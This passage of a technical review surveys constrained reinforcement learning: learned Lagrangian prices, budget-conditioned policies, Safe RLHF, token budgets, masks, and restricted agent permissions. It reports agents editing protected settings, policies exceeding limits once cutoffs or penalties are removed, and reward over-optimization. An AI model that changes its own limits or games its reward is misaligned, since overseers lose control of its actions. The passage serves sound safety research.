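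In the simplest version of that idea, the price is the value of λ that minimizes λ(d − c) + ½κλ², where c is the policy's average cost and κ sets the strength of the new term. This gives λ = (c − d)/κ for a policy over budget. With κ = 0.01, the price would respond at once to a change in the robot's behavior. But the robot would have to cross on 29% of deliveries to hold the price at 4, and on 34% to hold it at 9, so it would stay over budget. The paper bounds this kind of gap for policies stored in a table and trained with an entropy bonus.

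### Price-response curves on larger tasks

Spoor and colleagues studied changes in price beyond a one-decision example by training PPO agents at 25 fixed prices between 0.1 and 10 in eight simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each price. Cost fell as the price rose in every task. Reward also fell, except for slight rises over small ranges of price in the box-pushing task and the task where a one-legged robot hops. The researchers suspect that smoothing noisy results produced these exceptions.

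The price that met a given budget varied across tasks, and results at the same price varied a lot between seeds. The published curves are smoothed averages, so they wouldn't show an abrupt change like the delivery robot's even if it occurred in individual runs.

We should also expect real responses to be more gradual, because the price at which behavior changes differs between situations. The robot with two depots gains 4 from the shortcut at the first and 2 at the second, so it stops taking the shortcut at the second depot when the price passes 2 and at the first when it passes 4. A task with thousands of situations has thousands of such thresholds, and together they can look like a smooth slope.

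Spoor and colleagues also plotted reward against cost, and the shape of the curve suggests how sensitive a task is to the price. In one task, cutting the allowed cost below about 20 reduced the reward a lot, while raising it above 20 gained little. In another, the slope was roughly constant, like the delivery robot's. The slope is the price, so where it hardly changes, policies with very different costs are almost equally good at one price, and a small change in price can change the cost a lot.

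These curves come from agents trained from scratch at each price. An agent already trained at one price might respond differently to a new one. The first version of *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. In the button and box-pushing tasks, agents whose price changed during training did better than agents trained throughout at the best fixed price, and the researchers attribute the gain to differences in how learning progressed. If earlier prices affect the policy as well as the latest one, lowering the price and then restoring it might not restore the original policy. Testing this would only require changing the price partway through a run and then changing it back.

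### The budget as an input

A designer who expects the limit to change can train one policy for many limits. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that needs different limits on an empty highway and in a crowded city. Its method, CCPO, feeds the limit to the policy along with the observation.

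For the delivery robot, the budget is a more useful input than the price. A network that receives the budget can learn to cross on 25% of deliveries when the budget is 0.25 and on 10% when it is 0.1. At a price of 4, every crossing rate is equally good, so training a network with that price as input doesn't favor either rate.

CCPO collects experience at only a few budgets and has to fill in the rest. It does this in two steps. First it trains critics for reward and cost in the form

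Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d)

where ψ is a list of features of the state and action, and z is a list of weights that depends only on the budget d. Separating the two lets the critics estimate values at budgets that no agent has used. The second step computes an improved policy for each budget,

q(a | s, d) ∝ π(a | s, d) exp( (Q_r − λ_d Q_c) / τ_d )

and trains the network to copy it. The method finds the price λ_d and the temperature τ_d, which controls how sharply q favors the better actions, by solving a convex optimization problem for that budget. So CCPO still uses prices, but it works out a new one for each budget during training, and the finished policy doesn't need them.

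Yao and colleagues collected experience at budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested at 13 budgets from 10 to 70. They compared CCPO with two Lagrangian learners, based on SAC and DDPG, that simply received the budget as an extra input. They also tried blending the outputs of policies trained separately for the two nearest budgets. The table gives the average amount by which cost exceeded the budget, counting episodes within budget as zero.

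| Task | CCPO | SAC with budget input | DDPG with budget input | Blended PPO policies | Blended TRPO policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.6 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Car, circling | 1.6 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| Drone, circling | 0.3 | 13.2 | 19.6 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| Drone, running | 0.2 | 8.7 | 11.3 | 9.5 | 48.0 |
| Ant, running | 3.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

Giving a Lagrangian learner the budget as an input was not enough to make it stay within that budget. According to Yao and colleagues, three training budgets are too few for an ordinary policy network to learn how its behavior should change with the budget. Much of CCPO's advantage comes from its factored critic. Without it, the average excess over the budget in the drone-circling task rose from 0.3 to 8.7.

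The experiment shows that a policy can follow a changed budget without retraining, at least within and slightly beyond the range it trained on. The lowest budget was 10, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy would stop violating the limit if someone set the budget to zero. Such a policy also follows whatever budget it receives, so a robot that has learned to do this perfectly will cross on every delivery if someone sets its budget to 1.

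### The price as an input, with a running tally

The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues gives the policy the price as an input and keeps updating that price after deployment. It responds to a changed budget even more directly than CCPO. During training, the budget enters the reward only as a constant multiplied by the price, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. The budget therefore affects behavior only through the tally that updates the price, so a designer can change the budget at any time.

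Suppose the delivery robot trains this way at many different prices. It learns to take the shortcut when the price is below 4 and the long way when it is above 4. When the tally runs with a budget of 0.25, the robot crosses on one delivery in four. If the designer changes the budget to 0.1, the same network crosses on one in ten.

If the shortcut's reward rises to 15 after deployment, the network still switches routes at a price of 4 because its weights are frozen, so the tally still holds the robot to one crossing in four. This robot is better protected against a change in reward than one that keeps training, because the new reward never reaches its network. If the tally stops, though, the robot repeats whatever it does at the last price, which means always crossing at 3.985 and never crossing at 4.01.

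The published procedure is weak at the start of deployment because it begins with a price of zero. With a step size of 0.1, the robot would cross on every delivery for its first 54 rounds. These crossings are consistent with a guarantee about the long-run average. Starting at zero is harmless when the task is to visit several regions often enough, as in the tests by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, but near pedestrians the designer would have to start with a high price.

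### Adding a price to a policy that never had one

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) applies a multiplier to a policy trained without one. The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it was trained to copy a teacher. Its inputs include its history on the current task, the remaining budget and a target for future reward. It uses that history to adapt to a new task without changing its weights.

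A second output of the network, which they train separately, predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action. At deployment, their method, A-Lag, reweights the policy:

π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) exp( −λ ĉ(a) )

The price λ starts at zero and changes after each episode according to how far the cost was over or under budget.

The price works differently here than in training because the formula doesn't include the shortcut's reward and the effect depends on how strongly the policy already favors each action. If the delivery robot crosses on 25% of deliveries and predicts a cost of 1 for crossing, a price of 1 lowers the rate to 11% and a price of 3 lowers it to 1.6%. If it crosses on 99.9% of deliveries, a price of 3 lowers the rate only to 98%.

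Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, raising λ never raises the average predicted cost of the next action. The proof doesn't rule out a higher total cost over a whole episode, because different actions lead to different histories and the predictor covers only the next step.

They checked this with eight fixed prices from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments, using tasks from the training set. Higher prices lowered the reward in all five. They also lowered the share of episodes over budget in a grid world with a hidden goal and in two running tasks with a hidden speed limit. In two navigation tasks, where a robot can't sense hazards until it touches them, that share went up and down as the price rose. Raising the price in response to violations there could therefore lead to more of them.

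The sweep also gave each environment a price ceiling, the highest price up to which the agent kept at least 75% of its reward. These ceilings ranged from 1 to 30, so a price means little outside the environment where its effect was measured.

The adaptive price had modest effects on unseen tasks. The table compares the same network with the price held at zero and with it adapting.

| Environment | Episodes over budget, price zero | Episodes over budget, price adapting | Average cost, price zero | Average cost, price adapting |
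|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 20.9% | 18.0% | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| Navigation, point robot | 13.9% | 13.7% | 10.20 | 9.69 |
| Navigation, car | 20.1% | 16.4% | 14.28 | 11.80 |
| Running, half-cheetah | 18.2% | 15.8% | 3.89 | 3.59 |
| Running, ant | 21.0% | 18.4% | 3.54 | 4.08 |

The ant went over budget less often but by more each time, about 12 on average instead of 7, so its average cost rose. The policy would therefore look better if we counted only violations, but worse if we measured only average cost.

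In the same study, some policies copied a teacher that always started with the largest budget, and others copied one that started with many different budgets. In the grid world, varied budgets raised the reward and cut the average cost by about 0.8, with or without the adaptive price. In the other environments, the cost rose in some cases and fell in others. A policy apparently needs to see different budgets in training to use the input well. But the tests also used varied budgets, so part of the benefit may come from training under similar conditions.

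### A frozen policy in a changed world

If the shortcut's reward rises to 15 and nobody retrains the robot, a standard Lagrangian policy keeps crossing at the same rate. The claim that penalty-trained policies give up the limit when rewards change is therefore wrong in this case.

A policy that can see how much reward is at stake is an important exception. Suppose one parcel in ten carries an "urgent" label. The shortcut earns 15 for urgent parcels and 10 for the rest, the long way earns 6 for both, and the budget is 0.1 crossings per delivery. The best policy crosses for every urgent parcel and no others, and any price between 4 and 9 produces it.

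After deployment, the share of urgent parcels rises to half. The robot, whose policy is frozen, now crosses on half of its deliveries, five times the budget, although no weight, price or reward has changed. It learned during training which circumstances justify a violation, and those circumstances have become common. Raising the reward in a test without changing the labels would not have revealed this.

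There seem to be no published experiments that freeze a Lagrangian-trained policy and then change the stakes it can observe. It is therefore unknown how readily such policies violate a limit when they observe an unusually large gain from doing so, or whether they extrapolate to gains larger than any in training. Existing tests mostly change the environment's dynamics or layout instead.

The in-context experiments of Kwon and colleagues did change layouts, with goals and hazards mostly near the center in training and near the edge in the tests. Those policies copied a teacher, so they are indirect evidence at best. An earlier policy of the same type learned from recordings of a PPO agent's training with a Lagrange multiplier. On unseen half-cheetah tasks, it never exceeded the speed limit, but it failed to do the task, with negative reward in every episode.

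Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) ran a more direct test in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained eight constrained learning algorithms, each on one patient for every combination of three age groups and three types of diabetes or treatment. They then froze the policies and tested them on patients whose bodies respond differently to insulin, a difference the agents can't observe directly.

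Time in range is the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter. The risk index rises when glucose is dangerously high or low. The first three methods in the table use a learned multiplier, and CPO doesn't.

| Method | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
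| PPO with multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| Reward-constrained policy optimization | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |

The safety targets were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. All four methods met both targets on the patients they trained on and missed both on new patients. The penalty and the reward had not changed, so the policies had no new incentive to break the limit. They had learned doses that were safe for the training patients but less safe for others.

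The multipliers don't seem to have caused the drop. The three methods that use them lost 8 to 10 points of time in range, while four of the others lost 10 to 13. The eighth method controlled glucose badly on every patient. The comparison has no agent trained on reward alone, so it can't show whether constrained training made the policies more or less robust than ordinary training. Episodes also lasted seven days in the evaluation, up from one. If the scores for the training patients come from one-day episodes, some of the drop may be due to length, as in Bastani's cart-and-pole experiment.

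Adding a shield at test time recovered much of the loss. The shield forecasts each patient's glucose and makes actions with dangerous forecasts less likely. Unlike the frozen policy, its forecasting model can learn about a new patient from recent readings. For PPO with a multiplier, the shield raised time in range by 8 percentage points in type 1 diabetes, 14 in type 2 with an insulin pump, and 4 in type 2 without one, though glucose also fluctuated more in that last group.

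Training on a single patient is a harsh test, and a more varied training set would probably help. Zhang and colleagues report that their ALaM method, which learns a separate penalty weight for each state, generalizes well to scenarios it didn't train on. Robustness to new conditions may depend more on the range of training conditions than on whether a penalty or a block enforced the limit.

### Responding to a price is the intended design

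A defender of Lagrangian methods can reply that none of this is a fault. A designer who sets a budget above zero has accepted some violations and wants the agent to use them where they gain the most reward. If urgent parcels matter more, the robot should use its crossings on them. And as long as training keeps updating the multiplier, a change in reward that pushes the robot over its budget will raise the multiplier until the robot is back within it.

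That is a fair defense of a budget whose multiplier still adjusts, but not of a learned penalty that someone has fixed. The robot's penalty of 4 happened to offset the shortcut's advantage when the shortcut earned 10. It never measured the harm to pedestrians, so there is no reason to keep it at 4 when the reward rises to 15. But if a designer knows the actual harm of a crossing and sets a fixed penalty equal to it, a robot that crosses for a large enough gain is doing what the designer wanted.

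Even a working multiplier reacts only after violations have happened. Spoor and colleagues write that Lagrangian methods "are not strict constraint enforcers by design" and raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the real one. Such a margin helps with ordinary variation between runs, but it would not have been enough for the robot with urgent parcels, whose crossing rate rose fivefold.

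The multiplier also depends on an accurate count of violations. If the camera that records crossings fails, the count drops to zero, the multiplier falls from 4 to 0 in 160 rounds, and the robot starts crossing on every delivery. The multiplier stays at 0 because these crossings aren't counted.

Someone can edit the price, the budget or the reward, perhaps under pressure to deliver faster, and can also switch off a mask. But while the mask is on, raising the shortcut's reward won't get the robot into the yard, whereas a large enough reward will outweigh any fixed price.

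## Language models trained with learned prices or blocked outputs

Most of the agents discussed so far started with random weights, so anything they learned about a limit came from constrained training. A language model has already learned from a large amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. It can probably explain why a robot shouldn't drive through a yard full of pedestrians, and it may already avoid suggesting that route.

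A model that still avoids an action after a block is removed may have avoided it before the block was imposed. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), agents running on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did office tasks under rules that forbade one tool, and none used it in 840 runs. If someone trained these agents with the tool blocked and then unblocked it, zero violations would not be evidence that they had learned anything from the block.

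### What pretraining adds to the robot example

Masked training left the robot's logits at 3 for the long way and −3 for waiting, while the shortcut's logit stayed at its initial 0. Suppose a language model picks the route instead, and pretraining has already set the shortcut's logit.

| Shortcut's logit after pretraining | Crossing rate, mask removed |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 49.9% |

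The masked training is the same in all three rows. If training leaves the shortcut's logit alone, the removal test mostly measures pretraining.

Pretraining also affects how a model responds to a price. Reinforcement learning on language models usually penalizes the policy for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀. With that penalty, the best policy at price λ has the form

π_λ(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp( (r(a) − λ c(a)) / η )

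where r is the reward, c is the cost and η is the strength of the drift penalty. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses policies of this kind. For a model that chooses only between the shortcut and the long way, with η = 1, training at each price would lead to these crossing rates:

| Crossing rate before training | Price 4 | Price 3 | Price 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 98% |
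| 1% | 1% | 2.7% | 36% |

Without the drift penalty, any price below 4 eventually made the robot cross every time. With the penalty, the change is gradual, and a cautious starting model stays fairly cautious even when the price is zero. But this depends on η. At η = 0.1 and a price of 3, even the cautious model crosses on 99.6% of deliveries.

### Safe RLHF: separate scores for help and harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought constrained reinforcement learning into this process by scoring helpfulness and harm separately.

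Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model C, which is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

Ideally, no response would have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues constrained the average:

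maximize E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

Here d is a safety margin, so the average cost must be at most −d. Training adjusts a multiplier on the constraint, as in other Lagrangian methods. A model can satisfy the constraint and still produce harmful responses, because the negative costs of harmless responses offset the positive costs of harmful ones. With d = 0, nine responses at −1 and one at +8 average −0.1, which satisfies the constraint even though one response in ten is harmful.

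Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, for three rounds. Annotators judged 53.08% of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before training and 2.45% afterwards. In human comparisons, its Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Each round added newly labeled data, and the last two added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so these gains can't be attributed to the Lagrange multiplier alone.

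A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the effect of the learned multiplier. The lowest and highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. GPT-4 judged that weights of 1 and 2 did better on both, but not as well as the learned multiplier.

These results form a trade-off curve across separately trained models, so they don't show what a finished model would do if training resumed with a smaller penalty on harm. There is reason to expect harmful outputs to return, because the reward model never learned to score them lower. In the paper's own example, a detailed answer to "How to become a serial killer" ranks as more helpful than a refusal. Annotators for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, were likewise told to rate a detailed response fairly high for helpfulness even if it raises ethical concerns, and to give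 a bare refusal zero.

When the penalty weight is zero, the reward favors the harmful answer much as it favors the robot's shortcut. Dai and colleagues warn of a more extreme version of this risk, in which someone uses their published data to fine-tune a model with the objectives reversed.

### Successors that try to meet the constraint more reliably

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains against a pessimistic version of the cost limit, then tests whether the finished model meets the actual limit with high confidence. The test is a useful check on the final policy, but it uses the same limit the model was trained to meet. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the problem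 that the last policy can be bad even when the average over training is good.

In the experiment on the offline method with multiple preference oracles, the policy maximized safety subject to a minimum helpfulness score. The reported drop in violations from 0.2394 to 0.0006 therefore measures shortfalls in helpfulness, not harm.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. Removing that adjustment would restore the model's original behavior.

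No one appears to have published an experiment that lowers the penalty or raises the reward for harmful answers in a model trained with Safe RLHF or one of these successors, then measures how quickly the model stops avoiding such answers.

### A limit on the reward itself

A reward model only approximates human judgment, so training a language model to score too high on it can make the responses worse. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to keep training from pushing the score that high.

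*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reruns the method as a baseline and describes its steps. Researchers first train a model to maximize the reward model's score without constraints, and compare that score with a more trusted evaluation. The score at which the trusted evaluation peaks becomes the target, or "proxy point". They then train a new model to reach the target while staying close to the starting model. The multiplier can range from −1 to 1, so it can push the score up or, after an overshoot, back down.

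The resulting policy is tuned to a particular score, which it can reach without learning what makes an over-optimized response bad. Resuming training with a higher target would push it past the useful range again.

### Token budgets with a learned price

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and every token (a word or piece of a word) costs time and money. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget B for the average number of tokens and learned a price for exceeding it. A response of length L has the cost

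c = max( (L − B) / B, 0 )

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a 3,000-token answer has a constraint violation of 0.5, and any answer under 2,000 tokens has a violation of zero. An earlier version also rewarded answers for being shorter than the budget, and early in training the model began giving extremely short, useless answers. Liu and colleagues also cap the penalty weight so that a correct long answer still scores higher than a wrong short one.

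They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately at four budgets and tested it on four sets of math problems.

| Token budget in training | Accuracy | Average tokens in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| 1,750 | 49.1% | 2,410 |
| 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

Halving the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 shortened answers by a third and lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Each row is a separate training run, so the table doesn't show how an already trained model would respond to a different budget.

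All four models exceeded their budgets in the tests, although training had kept their average response length close to the budget. The test problems may have been harder. The tests also allowed responses of up to 32,000 tokens, whereas the training program cut off every response at about 4,000.

That makes the experiment a partial removal test, although Liu and colleagues don't present it as one. They trained a second model with a budget of 1,500 and the same cutoff. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult math competition, it averaged 5,140 tokens, more than the cutoff allowed in training. Before this training, the model averaged 15,218 tokens, so training made its answers much shorter but didn't teach it to stay under the cutoff when the cutoff wasn't enforced. The experiment has no control trained without the cutoff, so it can't separate the cutoff's effect from the price's.

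### Whether a cut-off answer costs anything

Reasoning models are also a good test of the idea that a model learns little from a block that carries no penalty. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) trained a model with a cutoff of 8,192 tokens, down from 32,768, and counted every cut-off answer as wrong. Token efficiency improved by 71%, but accuracy on AIME fell by 4.1 points.

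*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) instead left cut-off answers out of the update, so reaching the length limit carried no penalty. Dropping more of these answers made answers grow faster and settle closer to the maximum length, but dropping 30% of the eligible ones produced about the same growth as dropping them all.

The models and tasks differ, but the effect is in the same direction as with the robot's two filters. A robot that had to wait whenever it proposed the shortcut stopped proposing it, while one that still got its full reward kept proposing it.

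Ignoring cut-off attempts can also destabilize training. For the software-engineering agent in *SWE-Master* (2026), it led to a steady decline in reward and eventually to collapse. An earlier project found that the same technique stabilized training, and *SWE-Master* attributes the difference to its starting model and harder data.

### Masks over tokens

Constrained decoding is action masking applied to text. Before the model picks each token, a program masks every token that could not legally come next, for example under the rules of a programming language. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that masking guarantees any finished output follows the grammar, but not that the output is correct or that the model will ever finish.

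Developers often apply such a mask only when running the trained model. Suppose a model gives the shortcut a probability of 90%, the long way 6% and waiting 4%. With the shortcut masked, it picks the long way 60% of the time and waits 40%. The mask doesn't change the model's weights, so removing it returns the shortcut to 90%, and a removal test has no learned effect to measure.

If the mask is on during training, what the model learns depends on which probabilities enter the loss. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) trains a model to choose among conversation strategies and computes probabilities over only the permitted strategy labels, so the forbidden labels get no gradient, like the robot's masked shortcut.

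*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) generates training outputs with the mask on but computes the loss from the unmasked probabilities. Reinforcing a good output therefore takes probability away from forbidden tokens, but penalizing a bad one can make them more likely, as in "naive" action masking. The trained model scored 9.8 points higher on average than the untrained model with the same grammar. But *GrammarRL* keeps the mask on at test time, so those scores don't show how often the trained model would follow the grammar without it.

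A mask can also be part of the prompt. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained chess-playing language models with a list of allowed moves in each prompt. The model could still name a move outside the list, but doing so ended the attempt and brought a fixed penalty. If the model missed the best move, the program removed the moves already tried from the list and prompted the model again.

The removed moves were legal and sometimes good, so the model had no reason to learn that they were bad in themselves. The training rewarded it for following whatever list of allowed moves it received. Such a model could follow a new limit without retraining, but this training would give it no reason to refuse a dangerous action on the list.

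### Agents that must stop without a cutoff

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) come closest to a proper removal test on language-model agents in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to write code that operates simulated phone apps and to navigate a small grid world. Each prompt set a budget of steps, tokens or app calls, and the environment reported what was left after each turn.

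Before this training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its episodes, even though the budget was in the prompt.

Lamb and colleagues compared ten ways of training with a budget, including the five below. In all five, a successful run within budget earned a reward of 1. The last column gives the average gap between each method's success rate and the best method's at the same budget, counting only tasks finished within budget.

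| Method | What happened at the budget in training | Reward for finishing the task over budget | Gap to best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | The run ended | Impossible | 7.6 points |
| Gate | The run continued | 0 | 3.3 points |
| Gate-Neg | The run continued | −1 | 6.0 points |
| Rate | The run continued | 1 minus a learned price | 7.5 points |
| Dual | The run continued | 1 minus a learned price and a charge for the size of the overrun | 2.9 points |

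Trunc and Gate are the most useful pair to compare. An agent that needs more than its budget normally gets no reward under either, but a Gate agent also learns from what it did after the budget ran out. That experience seems to have improved results even when only work within budget counted. But most methods had only one training run per setting, and repeated runs of another method differed by around 10 points at some budgets.

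Rate's weak result shows how a learned price can fail to influence the policy. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task and budget and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If all eight fail and go over budget, each receives the same penalty, so none beats the average and the price has no effect, however high it is. In this case, Dual's extra penalty still favors a 20% overrun over a 60% one.

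Lamb and colleagues ran the removal test by turning off any cutoff and measuring how often agents finished within budget on their own. Gate-Neg generally did best, probably because it was the only one of the five methods that always ranked a failure within budget above a success over budget. No method complied perfectly, and Lamb and colleagues say a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

The paper also warns that a Trunc agent's perfect compliance in training is not evidence that it has learned to stop. It plots compliance as curves and gives no summary figure for Trunc, which makes it hard to quantify the most important comparison here, between blocked and penalized agents after the block is removed.

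The agents also adapted to budgets they had not seen in training. The larger model trained with six budgets ranging from 10 to 29 steps, and the better methods kept their advantage in tests with 4 to 36 steps. Agents trained with Gate or Dual made about 1.9 app calls per step when they had 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, simply giving a robot's policy the budget as an input had worked badly. Pretraining may help a language model interpret an unfamiliar budget, but the tasks and training methods also differ.

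### Blocked tools and restricted permissions

Developers restrict the tools and permissions of agents with computer access because these agents can do damage. Most published tests apply the restrictions only after training. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents with normal permissions and under stricter security settings. On tasks that the settings did not block by design, the strictest settings lowered the success rate from 77.2% to 67.5% for one version of GPT-5.6 and from 82.5% to 79.3% for another. The agents' weights never changed, so lifting the restrictions would restore their original behavior.

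*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) records attempted and successful changes to protected settings separately, because a block can hide how often a model tries to make them. *Permission Denied* notes that an agent leaves no trace in such a log if it anticipates a rule and never attempts the forbidden action.

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) defined how much authority each task needs and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use no more than that. They consider the learned restraint a useful additional layer but still recommend permission gates and sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated environment.

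No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a language-model agent with a tool blocked and then gives it the tool. Such a test would need to compare the agent with a control trained with the tool available and with the original model before this training. The comparison with the original model would show whether any avoidance of the tool came from the block or from pretraining. The tasks should be ones where using the tool helps.
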